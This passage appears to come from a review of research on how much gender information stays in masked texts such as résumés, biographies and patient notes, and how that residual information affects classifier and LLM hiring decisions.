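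PMI overstates how much rare words reveal about gender. A word that occurs in a single biography, about a woman, has a PMI of log 2, or 0.69, higher than that of "volunteer". Mutual information corrects for this by averaging the PMI over all four combinations of word present or absent and woman or man, weighted by how common each combination is. The mutual information is 0.012 bits for "volunteer" and 0.001 for the rare word. Knowing a person's gender for certain would take one bit, so even "volunteer" supplies only about 1% of the information needed.

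Significance tests also help rule out associations that arise by chance. In *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, Chang and McKeown (2019) studied 284,000 student reviews of computer science professors, in which 72% of the sentences were about men. They discarded reviews of men at random until the genders were balanced, then tested whether each word occurred unusually often for one gender. With 10,000 words and a 5% threshold, about 500 would pass by chance, so they divided the threshold by the number of tests. More than 200 nouns, verbs and adjectives still passed, including "respond", "kind" and "caring" for women and "challenge", "brilliant" and "arrogant" for men.

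The TF-IDF comparison of the residency letters had no such test. Alexander and colleagues combined all the women's letters into one document and all the men's into another. With only two documents, every word that occurs in both gets the same adjustment for rarity, so the method amounts to comparing word frequencies.

All these methods examine one word at a time, so "navy" and "fleet" both score highly even if one adds nothing to the other. Sparse regression considers the words together. It chooses the weights θ that minimise

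Σ prediction error + λ × Σ |θ|,

where the first sum covers the texts and the second covers the words. The second part is the penalty on the weights, and a larger λ leaves fewer words. If two words carry nearly the same information, the method may keep either one, so a word's absence from the list doesn't show that it is neutral.

Repeating the procedure on different splits shows which word choices are stable. Leininger and colleagues' gender classifier for the middle-sized Qwen model kept *Fachkraft* in all 30 runs, whereas the ethnicity classifier for the same model kept its most frequent word, *kulturell* ("cultural"), in only six. Each run trained on 24 of the same 30 profiles, so any two runs shared at least 18 profiles and their results are not independent.

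For models without readable weights, researchers often use SHAP. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the model's output. The value for word *i* in a text of *n* words is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S is any set of the other words, |S| is its size and f is the model's output when it has only those words. The formula adds the words in every possible order and averages the change that word *i* makes.

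Suppose a model assigns "woman" a probability of 0.50 with no words, 0.80 with "nurse", 0.70 with "children" and 0.84 with both. "Nurse" adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.22. "Children" adds 0.20 or 0.04, which averages 0.12. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.84. Averaging matters because the credit a word gets depends on the order in which the words are added. In the table for Gemini 3 Flash, activities raised the score by 0.30 and hobbies by 0.12, but hobbies were added last and might have raised it more if added first.

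A text with 20 different words has over a million possible sets of words, so software only estimates the values. Because of the computation required, Alexander and colleagues analysed just 100 letters with LLaMA-2. They warn that the software sometimes assigns values to fragments of words. LIME, a related method, mostly picked out words such as "of" and "has" when Saran and George applied it to BERT. Even exact values would explain only the model, so a word that the model doesn't use gets a value of zero, however strongly it is associated with gender in the texts.

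### Sentences with almost no gendered words

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, used PMI the other way round, to find words with little connection to gender. Their method, UnStereoEval, scores each word by

δ(word) = PMI(word, "she") − PMI(word, "he").

They calculated the scores by counting which words occurred close to each pronoun in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They picked 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences that combined each one with "he" or "she". They then made a copy of every sentence with the other pronoun, and discarded pairs in which either sentence sounded unnatural or any word's score was further from zero than a chosen limit.

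Belem and colleagues counted a language model as neutral on a sentence pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The 28 models they tested were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs. For "We appreciate that he's here" and its counterpart with "she", 22 models preferred "he". Lowering the limit on gendered words barely changed the results for the shortest new sentences. On those sentences, Mixtral strongly favoured "he", while MPT 30B strongly favoured "she".

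Part of this may be due to how common the pronouns are. PMI corrects for the overall frequency of "he" and "she", but the test of neutrality doesn't. If "he" is more than 1.65 times as common as "she" in the training text, a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would fail the test on a sentence with no gender clues. That could explain why some models lean towards "he", but not why others lean towards "she".

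The filter also considers only the most gendered word in a sentence, so a sentence can pass with several weak clues that together favour one gender. Six people judged about 97% of sampled sentences neutral, but people may not notice such a combination.

An audit can show that texts still contain clues to gender by finding a difference between a prompted model's guesses for women's texts and its guesses for men's. The model's guess about a single text is no evidence that the text contains a clue.

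### Whose gender, and why the text differs

A classifier may also detect the wrong person's gender. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained separate BERT-style classifiers to predict the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. The classifier for the person described averaged 70% accuracy across women and men on its own task but 44% on the addressee's gender. The speaker classifier averaged 78% on its own task but 47% on the gender of the person described. These figures come from sentences that crowdworkers had rewritten to make the gender clear, so they show that the three tasks differ but not how much gender information remains in masked text.

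In a separate test on Wikipedia, Dinan and colleagues removed gendered words and then names. The classifier had three possible labels, "masculine", "feminine" and "neutral", so random guessing would score 33%.

| Text | Masculine correct | Feminine correct | Neutral correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 88.2% | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Without gendered words | 86.9% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
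| Without gendered words and names | 82.1% | 82.5% | 55.2% | 73.3% |

About half of the drop in the average score comes from the neutral pages. Typical words on those pages include "volcanic" and "glacial", so the classifier was partly learning to tell people from places. Scores for men and women fell by only about six points, but Dinan and colleagues did not balance occupations, so occupational differences between the men and women may explain much of the remaining gender signal.

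Even a high score from a well-designed audit shows that women's and men's texts differ in ways the classifier can use, but not that anybody wrote unfairly. Students may call female professors "caring" because they judge women by a stereotype, or because those professors answered more of their emails. Leininger and colleagues likewise describe recoverable gender as a precondition for discrimination, not as evidence of it.

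Field and Tsvetkov tried to separate biased wording from the other reasons a classifier can guess gender correctly. Their classifier predicted the gender of the politician or celebrity a Facebook comment addressed. They give the example of "UR hot!", which is an unsolicited remark if the person had posted about tennis but an answer if the person had asked "Do I look ok?" If women ask that question more often, a classifier will link "hot" to women even when commenters treat both genders alike.

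To control for topic, they used propensity matching. A separate model estimated the probability that a woman had written the original post, based only on its text. They paired each woman's post with a man's post that had nearly the same probability, discarded unmatched posts, and kept equal numbers of comments on women's and men's posts. They also replaced names and gendered words. Traits such as nationality are harder to match, so they used adversarial training for these. A second network is trained to predict which individual a comment addresses from the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier is trained to prevent this.

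After all these controls, the classifier correctly classified 59.7% of comments to celebrities and 51.4% of those to politicians, while always choosing the more common gender would have been right 64% and 82% of the time. Together with the F1 scores, these results imply a macro recall of about 57% and 53%. Some signal therefore remained, but it was weak.

It is uncertain whether that signal is bias. The comments that the classifier most confidently labelled as addressed to female celebrities were often about appearance, which is consistent with bias. Field and Tsvetkov also tested whether the classifier could distinguish people's reports of slights about gender from reports of slights about race and other traits. It was right 57.0% of the time after training on celebrities and 49.9% after training on politicians, while always answering "not gender" would have scored 56.1%. Their method of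 comparing only texts written in similar circumstances is still the right one for an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about wording. They acknowledge that other differences may remain, such as photos attached to the posts.

### How well people guess

People can do as well as language models when the clues are obvious. Tan and colleagues showed their résumés to 32 volunteers and revealed the added details one category at a time. Once all the details were visible, the volunteers guessed gender with an F1 score of 0.96, within the models' range. However, these details were deliberately stereotyped, as they were for the models.

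With subtler clues, people have usually done worse than trained classifiers. In *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers guessed the writer's gender for 300 reviews and were less accurate than the researchers' model. *Bleaching Text* (2018) compared people with classifiers on tweets by 200 users. When Dutch speakers judged Dutch tweets, a classifier that was given 200 tweets per user and used abstract features instead of words did slightly better. When people judged tweets in a foreign language, they beat word-based classifiers trained on other languages and roughly matched the abstract one. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people rely too heavily on stereotypical words, while classifiers also pick up less obvious patterns.

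People can also see gender in descriptions that seem neutral overall. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), 320 US participants rated how likely physical attributes were for a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Human-written attributes had similar average ratings for men (4.27), women (4.20) and non-binary people (4.05). But some attributes had clearly different ratings for different genders, and these differences cancelled out in the averages.

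None of these experiments asked people to guess gender from real masked résumés or reference letters, which is what a recruiter would be doing. Recruiters who rely on obvious stereotypes would probably guess gender less accurately than a trained classifier. They would also tend to be wrong about the same people, such as men who bake or women who build computers.

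## How the remaining clues affect decisions

A program that can guess gender from a masked résumé may still treat women and men alike. Their treatment differs only if a clue changes the decision, and a model learns to use a clue in its decisions only if the clue helps produce the answers that its training or task rewards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier sorts masked biographies into surgeons and other physicians. Women make up 15% of the surgeons and 50% of the other physicians. In both groups, 30% of women's biographies and 10% of men's mention family, so the mention appears in 13% of surgeons' biographies and 20% of other physicians'. If the rest of a biography makes the two jobs equally likely, a mention of family lowers the probability of "surgeon" from 50% to 39%. If the classifier picks the more likely job, it labels everyone with the mention "other physician" and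 everyone without it "surgeon". Its accuracy in these borderline cases rises from 50% to 53.5%, but it correctly labels 90% of the male surgeons and only 70% of the female ones.

If women made up the same share of both jobs, the mention would reveal just as much about gender, but it would not help the classifier tell the jobs apart.

A clue can affect a decision even if the model doesn't infer gender from it. For example, a model might score "decisive" applicants higher because it treats decisiveness as a merit. If men's résumés contain the word more often, men benefit on average.

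### Amazon's recruiting tool

A model trained on past hiring data can learn to use gender clues. In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon had started the project in 2014 and trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the program did not rate applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

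According to Reuters' sources, the program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common in male engineers' résumés. Amazon changed the models to treat the known terms neutrally but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while the sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

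The penalty on "women's" makes sense if male applicants had been hired at a higher rate, or if the program gave higher scores to applicants who resembled the typical past applicant. A surplus of men among past applicants doesn't explain it by itself, because if Amazon had hired the same proportion of women and men, the word would have been little help in predicting who was hired. The Reuters account doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

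*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Predicting jobs from 397,340 biographies

Amazon published no data, so the founding experiment on masked text and decisions is *Bias in Bios*. De-Arteaga and colleagues set out to imitate software that searches the web for people in a given profession. They collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by looking for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professors, with 118,400 biographies, to rappers, with 1,406. The median biography is 72 tokens long.

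The researchers removed the opening sentence, which states the job, and trained three classifiers to predict the job from the rest. The first was a logistic regression on which words were present, the second used the average of the words' vectors, and the third was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order. They trained each classifier once with first names, gendered pronouns and titles left in the text and once with them removed.

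To test whether this masking hid gender, they trained separate gender classifiers on a balanced sample. They kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies for each gender and drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each, or 42,000 in total. The word-based classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, against a baseline of 50%.

Some of that signal is explicit, since the neural network gave the most attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", none of which the masking had removed. The two percentages therefore show how much gender information this masking left, and a longer word list would probably have lowered them.

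For the effect on decisions, De-Arteaga and colleagues used the true positive rate gap. The true positive rate is the share of people in a job whom the classifier correctly assigns to it, and the gap for each job is

gap = P(correct job | woman in that job) − P(correct job | man in that job).

The researchers found that classifiers tended to recognise women better in jobs held mostly by women, and men better in jobs held mostly by men. If masking had removed every gender clue, these gaps would be zero in the long run, because the classifier would receive the same mix of texts for women and men in each job. The table shows the correlation between the gap and the share of women in each job.

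| Classifier | Complete text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the occupations, but not how large the gaps are. If masking had halved every gap, the correlation would have stayed the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that masking reduced the gaps with almost no loss of overall accuracy, although some remained very large. The fall in the correlations is harder to interpret because each correlation is based on only 28 occupations.

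The remaining gaps don't show that the classifiers used gender. Women and men in the same job may have different specialties, and a classifier may recognise the more common specialty better. Changing only the explicit markers is a better test of their effect. When the researchers removed first names and swapped the other gendered words, the predicted job changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-based classifier, 12.2% with averaged vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. The word-based classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap to male words, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of them as models. Implicit markers can't be tested as cleanly, because swapping a career or a way of writing would change the biography itself.

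### How a gap makes an imbalance worse

If a classifier recognises women in an occupation less often than men, a recruiter using it would find a smaller share of women than the occupation contains. In the test set, 14.6% of surgeons were women, and the word-based classifier recognised 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men. It was given the complete text, so it could use names and pronouns. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it found.

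De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the minority gender in a job also has the lower true positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

odds of woman among those recognised = odds of woman in the job × (women's true positive rate / men's true positive rate).

For the surgeons, the ratio of the two rates is 0.77. If the people recognised in one round became the whole pool for the next and the ratio stayed at 0.77, women would make up about 4% of the pool after five rounds.

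The researchers simulated ten such rounds using the neural network. After each round, they predicted a new gap from a line fitted to the gaps across occupations, so the disadvantage grew as the minority shrank. This is a strong assumption, because a pattern across 28 jobs at one time may not describe how a single job changes. The simulation also adds nobody to the pool, whereas medical schools produce new surgeons every year. It shows that repeated filtering can compound an imbalance, but it does not predict how quickly that would happen.

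The gap also matters only if somebody acts on the label. If the classifier labels a female surgeon a physician, a recruiter who searches only the "surgeon" results will miss her. Men in nursing and other jobs held mostly by women face the same problem.

### More attention to "women"

The neural network gives every word an attention weight, which determines how much the word contributes to the vector for the whole biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these weights between the occupation classifier trained on complete text and the one trained on masked text. In all 28 occupations, the masked-text classifier gave "women" a larger weight. The weights for "wife" and "husband" also rose, but by less.

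The researchers conclude that the classifier uses such words as proxies for gender once the pronouns are gone. That is plausible, but part of the rise may occur simply because the attention weights in a biography add up to 1, so deleting some words leaves more weight for the others. Comparing the rise for "women" with the rise for neutral words would have separated the two effects. "Women" can also describe the work itself, as in "women's health", although that was equally true before masking.

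The classifier also gave some weight to the word "women" in jobs where the true positive rate gap was close to zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can use gender information without creating a gap. Gender information may help the model separate two similar jobs with different shares of women, as in the hypothetical example of surgeons and physicians, but make little difference elsewhere.

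They then gave the classifier trained on masked text some biographies that still contained "she". This classifier gave the word much more attention than the classifier trained with pronouns did, even though it had never seen "she" in training. It started from ready-made word vectors, in which "she" is presumably close to words such as "woman". A pronoun that the masking misses might therefore have an unusually large effect on a model trained without pronouns.

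### Newer models on the same biographies

Modern language models still have gender gaps on this task. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families with more than 12 million prompts. They put different first names into a fixed set of biographies and asked the models for each person's job. For occupations with a gender imbalance, the models had higher true positive rates when the name matched the majority gender. Because the rest of the text stayed the same, differences in specialty can't explain the result.

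An and colleagues also measured how feminine or masculine each name was in the models' internal vectors. These measurements matched real statistics on the gender of people with those names, but they predicted the models' biased answers only to a limited extent. So even when a model represents gender clearly, that representation may not reliably predict its decisions.

In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 correctly identified the occupations of 69.2% of the men and 76.4% of the women in a reduced version of the biographies, before any attempt to remove bias. The reported true positive rate gap was 6 points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations was 28.5 points. The root-mean-square measure squares the gaps before averaging them, so a gap in favour of women in one job cannot cancel a gap in favour of men in another. Chance probably inflates this measure, since a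 reduced dataset may contain very few women or men in some jobs.

Neither study repeats the comparison between complete and masked biographies, so the most direct evidence on how masking changes these gaps still comes from the 2019 classifiers.

### Screening with stereotyped details

Recent work on masked résumés instead adds clues on purpose. For the Singapore experiment, Tan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each of 100 job advertisements, five from each of 20 occupations. They asked for small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, so that the scores had room to rise. Another 4,000 versions of these résumés had an added section that signalled one of two genders and one of four ethnic groups. Eighteen language models judged all 4,100 résumés.

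The F1 scores for recovering gender range from 0.911 to 0.980, but they come from only three of those models and are high partly because the researchers chose stereotypical details. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score. Adding activities raised its F1 score by 0.33, adding volunteering raised it by 0.10, and adding hobbies raised it by 0.24.

The volunteers' F1 score of 0.96 makes the human comparison look closer than it is. Even with every detail visible, they answered "cannot determine" for gender in 22.5% of cases. The score must exclude these cases, because it could not be much above 0.87 if they counted as misses. When two volunteers both chose a gender for the same résumé, they agreed in 14 of 15 pairs.

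Tan and colleagues tested two kinds of screening. In the direct comparison, they gave a model a résumé with the added section and the original without it, once in each order, and the model chose the better one or a tie. In the scoring test, the model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's résumés got the highest score for the job.

| Result | Direct comparison | Separate scores |
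|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | Each group wins 50% | Every version ties for the top score |
| Average gap between the best and worst of the eight groups | 6.5 points | 6.3 points |
| The same gap when models also had to explain their answers | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Gender pattern | Men ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian applicants, women among Malay and Indian applicants | Men ranked higher in all four ethnic groups |

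Ethnicity mattered more than gender. Chinese men ranked first most often in both tests, while Indian applicants ranked lowest in the direct comparison and Malay women ranked lowest in the scoring test. In the scoring test, men ranked 0.8 to 1.2 places above women of the same ethnicity, out of eight places. The gaps in the table overstate the bias somewhat, because chance alone would almost always produce some difference between the best and worst of eight groups.

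The top-score measure also depends heavily on how finely a model grades. In a check on four models, the average group reached the top score 67% of the time with Mistral Small and 6.5% with GPT-5 mini. A single point can decide who ties for first place, so a low rate may mean that a model makes many small distinctions, whatever it bases them on.

It is hard to tell whether the gender gap in scores comes from gender. The men's versions include robotics clubs and building computers, and the women's include baking and K-pop, so a model might simply rate the men's activities as more relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues argue that relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the ethnic groups ranked similarly across types of jobs and because résumés that differed only in their languages still received different results, but both findings concern ethnicity. The gender rankings did vary by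 type of job. Of the 18 models, 12 ranked Chinese men first in male-dominated jobs, and only 4 did so in female-dominated ones. Either a stereotype about who belongs in a job or a judgement about which hobbies suit it could explain this difference.

Agreement among the 18 models doesn't resolve this either, because they all judged the same 40 sets of details. A shared preference for robotics would produce the same agreement as a shared preference for men.

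### Recovery without a detectable effect

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), a response to the Singapore study, found that models could often identify a candidate's ethnic background from clues in a résumé, but that these clues had almost no effect on scores. The study didn't test gender, so it bears only on the general question of whether clues that reveal a trait also affect decisions. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and added text about community work and interests to make 620 versions with identical language skills. Nine open models identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

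When the models scored the same résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The shortlisting test was weak because the applicants met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted all of them, so those models could not show a gap. A harder selection might have revealed a difference.

Chen and Xiao also found that the form of the question can make models appear biased. When the models had to choose between two résumés, they mostly picked whichever came first. In forced choices against an Anglo applicant, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination against minority applicants. Once the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the difference disappeared. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and reversed the order, so this objection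 applies less to their direct comparison. But their added section may still have helped applicants just by making the résumé look more complete.

### Wording that raises a salary estimate

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of gendered wording by having language models estimate salaries for 300 résumés. Each résumé had versions that combined a woman's or man's name, title and pronouns with a female-coded or male-coded description. Each description had an opening adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence about colleagues. For example, a female-coded version might call the applicant "understanding" and a "people manager", and a male-coded one "technical" and a "technical lead". Work history, education and skills stayed the same.

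The researchers prompted each model to act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The table shows how much the estimate rose or fell when they switched one element from its female to its male version and kept the other fixed. Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Recruiter: name, title and pronouns | Recruiter: descriptions | Expert: name, title and pronouns | Expert: descriptions |
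|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4%* | +1.0% | −0.2%* | +1.5% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +0.5%* | +1.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +2.0% | +1.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +0.5%* | +2.9% |

The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the explicit markers reliably raised it in only four. Deleting names and pronouns would therefore leave a large part of the gap.

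The models seem to have favoured the wording of certain descriptions, probably without using it as a proxy for gender. Every résumé already stated the applicant's gender, so "technical lead" gave the models no new information about it, and in seven of the eight cases the effect did not differ significantly between women's and men's names. Such a preference hurts women only if their real résumés contain less of the favoured wording. The preference may also be partly reasonable, since a technical lead and a people manager do different work and may earn different salaries.

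The differences between the descriptions were also blunter than most real ones. A language model wrote the descriptions to fit stereotypes, and the researchers did not check them with human raters. The results show that wording can change a salary estimate when the facts stay the same, but they do not show how much the wording women and men actually use changes it.

### When models favour women

A model that uses gender may favour either women or men. Experiments with explicit names show this most clearly. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, with experience, education and skills assigned at random. All five models scored women higher than men with the same qualifications. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points out of 100 higher than men, and Black men 0.30 points lower than white men.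 With a cut-off of 80 points, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women 1.4 percentage points more likely, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely.

Gao and colleagues had 13 models decide whether to call applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Ten models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points, and two showed no detectable gap. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, by 1.9 points.

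The researchers read this as a reversal between generations of models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and the others from 2024 or later. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only older model in the test, and it favoured women in the experiment that VoxDev describes. The models gave a score in one experiment and a yes or no in the other, and the résumés and prompts also differed. The direction of bias can evidently change with the task, even within one model.

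Gao and colleagues suggest that newer models moved towards women and minorities during the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Each stage of that training made OLMo 3 more likely to write about a woman when the prompt left gender open. But *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* reports that the raw model already assumed a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of 84 occupations, so later training can't be the only cause of that model's tilt. These results also measure how often the model assumes a worker is a woman, not whether it prefers to hire women.

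A model's gender preference can also depend on whether it compares applicants directly or rates them separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women overall. The preference was stronger in occupations with more women (correlation 0.48). The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender, with the models picking the first CV 63.5% of the time. When the models rated each CV alone, the gender difference was negligible.

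Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The models slightly preferred "Candidate A", but when each label was assigned equally often to women and men, they chose both genders equally often. Without names, the women's and men's CVs in this experiment were identical, so the result is not evidence that masking names would be enough for real applications.

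## Editing the text to remove the remaining clues

Deleting the names makes two otherwise identical CVs indistinguishable, but real applications also differ in their facts and wording. An employer who wants to keep those differences from revealing gender has to edit the applications further before a person or program reads them. The mildest option is to delete a longer list of words, and the most drastic is to have a language model rewrite the text until a second model can no longer predict the person's gender.

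### Longer word lists and deleted hobbies

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) tested increasingly severe edits on 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. The firms' records included each applicant's self-reported gender and whether they received a callback.

Women and men may have different skills and work histories, so Parasurama and Sedoc first matched their résumés. For each man's résumé, they looked for a woman's with the same level of degree, the same broad field of study and at most two years' difference in experience. They also used a dictionary to pick out the skills, job titles and job-related keywords in each résumé and averaged the word vectors for these terms. The averages for the two résumés had to have a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. This left 348,000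 résumés, half of them from women.

They then applied the edits one after another and measured how well a classifier could still identify gender. The word-count classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores. BigBird is a BERT-like model that can process long documents. The last column compares only people who applied for the same job.

| Edits so far | Classifier | AUC | AUC within jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
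| None, before matching | Word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| None, after matching | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, email addresses and links deleted | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Listed gendered words also deleted | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Hobbies also deleted | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| No further edits | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 100 most predictive words also deleted | BigBird | 0.81 | 0.80 |
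| 1,000 deleted | BigBird | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 deleted | BigBird | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 deleted | BigBird | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 deleted | BigBird | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 deleted | BigBird | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 deleted | BigBird | 0.54 | 0.52 |

BigBird reached 0.82 on the same text on which the word-count model reached only 0.75, despite the apparent steady progress in the first five rows. An employer who tested the edited résumés only with the word-count model would have underestimated how much gender information they contained.

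The list of gendered words had only 29 entries. It included "he", "him" and "fraternity" but not "his" or "brother", which were both among BigBird's 20 strongest signs of a man. "Actress", "mom" and "lady" also stayed in the text and were among the strongest signs of a woman. Some of the 0.82 therefore comes from explicit gender markers, though probably not much. Deleting the 100 most predictive words should have removed all five, and the AUC fell by only 0.01.

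A longer list would catch such words, but not the names of organisations. The list included "fraternity" and "sorority", but Greek letters from the names of student societies still indicated gender. "Psi", "chi" and "tau" pointed to men, and "gamma", "omega" and "zeta" to women. "Eagle" and "scout" probably came from Eagle Scout, a rank that the Boy Scouts of America long reserved for boys. "Grace" and "hopper" probably came from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing.

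Parasurama and Sedoc found that deleting hobbies made almost no difference, but they removed only the words on Wikipedia's list of hobbies, not the whole section in which applicants describe their interests. "Ballet" was still one of the strongest signs of a woman afterwards. Removing the whole section would catch more, but it would miss clues in other sections, where an applicant may list a scouting rank under awards or a conference under education. Hobbies were much more informative in the Singapore résumés, where Tan and colleagues had chosen them to fit stereotypes.

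### Deleting the words that predict gender best

For the later rows, Parasurama and Sedoc used SHAP to rank words by their influence on BigBird's guesses, then deleted them from the test résumés in that order. Deleting the first few thousand words had little effect, presumably because many of the top words, such as "wellesley" (a women's college), are decisive when they occur but missing from most résumés. The AUC came close to 0.5 only after 40,000 words were deleted, and a list that long probably includes most ordinary English words.

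Even the 0.54 may be too low, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after each deletion. Suppose two words always occur together and jointly multiply the odds that the applicant is a man by 1.5. A classifier may split this evidence equally, so that each word multiplies the odds by about 1.22. If an editor deletes one word, the old classifier still multiplies the odds by only 1.22 for the other. A retrained classifier would give the remaining word the full 1.5, so the deletion would hide nothing. The old classifier may also do badly because résumés with thousands of missing words are unlike anything in its training data.

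Like the retrained classifier, a screening program that an employer trains on edited résumés can learn whatever proxies for gender remain after editing.

To measure how much the deletions impaired screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second BigBird model to predict callbacks from the résumé and a short job description. Its performance began to decline only after the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.7, which took at least 10,000 deletions. They conclude that hiding gender completely from a screening algorithm significantly reduces its performance.

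That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because they also tested the screening model on the edited résumés without retraining it. A screener trained on edited text might make better use of the remaining words, so the study may overstate the loss in predictive accuracy as well as the benefit. Predicting callbacks less accurately is also sometimes desirable for the employer. If recruiters had favoured men, a model that no longer detected gender would be less likely to reproduce that preference.

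### Patient notes and a retrained classifier

In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) did retrain their classifiers, using notes that doctors and other health workers wrote about patients. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for making no mistakes. If half the patients are women and the classifier makes as many mistakes on women as on men, a score of 0.2 means it is right 60% of the time, and 0.88 means 94%.

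Researchers deleted 20 hand-picked words, including the common pronouns, from a collection of about 1,300 notes. They then trained BERT and Clinical BERT, a version further trained on medical notes, to predict the patient's gender.

| Notes and training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes, one pass through the training data | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 words deleted, one pass | −0.06 | 0.00 |
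| 20 words deleted, ten passes | 0.88 | 0.56 |

After one training pass, the deletions seemed to have hidden gender completely. With more training, BERT used other words to recover nearly all of its original score. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher stopped training too early.

Minot and colleagues then let the data choose the words. They ranked all words by frequency, separately for women's and men's notes, and compared the two rankings. Apart from a constant, a word with rank *f* in the women's notes and rank *m* in the men's contributes

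|1/f^(1/3) − 1/m^(1/3)|^(3/4)

to the total difference, so a gap between common words counts for more than one between rare words. A word that ranks 8th in one set and 64th in the other contributes 0.35. One that ranks 1,000th and 8,000th contributes only 0.11, although the ratio is the same.

They applied this method to the records of 46,520 intensive-care patients. The most gendered words included pronouns, family words such as "husband" and "daughter", and medical terms such as "hysterectomy". Deleting the top 268 words, which made up 10% of the total difference, lowered the score for predicting gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Further deletions had much less effect until the deleted words made up nearly 80% of the difference. By then the score was about zero, but many notes were drastically shorter.

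The fall to 0.2 is a much better result than the hand-picked list achieved, probably because 268 words cover more of the overlapping clues than 20 do. The score might still rise with longer training, as it did on the smaller collection.

Most of the medical information survived. Minot and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the ten most common diagnoses, and for six of them the score barely fell until the deletions reached the 80% level. Only the classifier for urinary tract infection lost all its predictive power. It had been weak from the start, with a score of about 0.2. Women made up 61% of the patients with that diagnosis, so some of the words that helped to predict it were probably also clues to gender.

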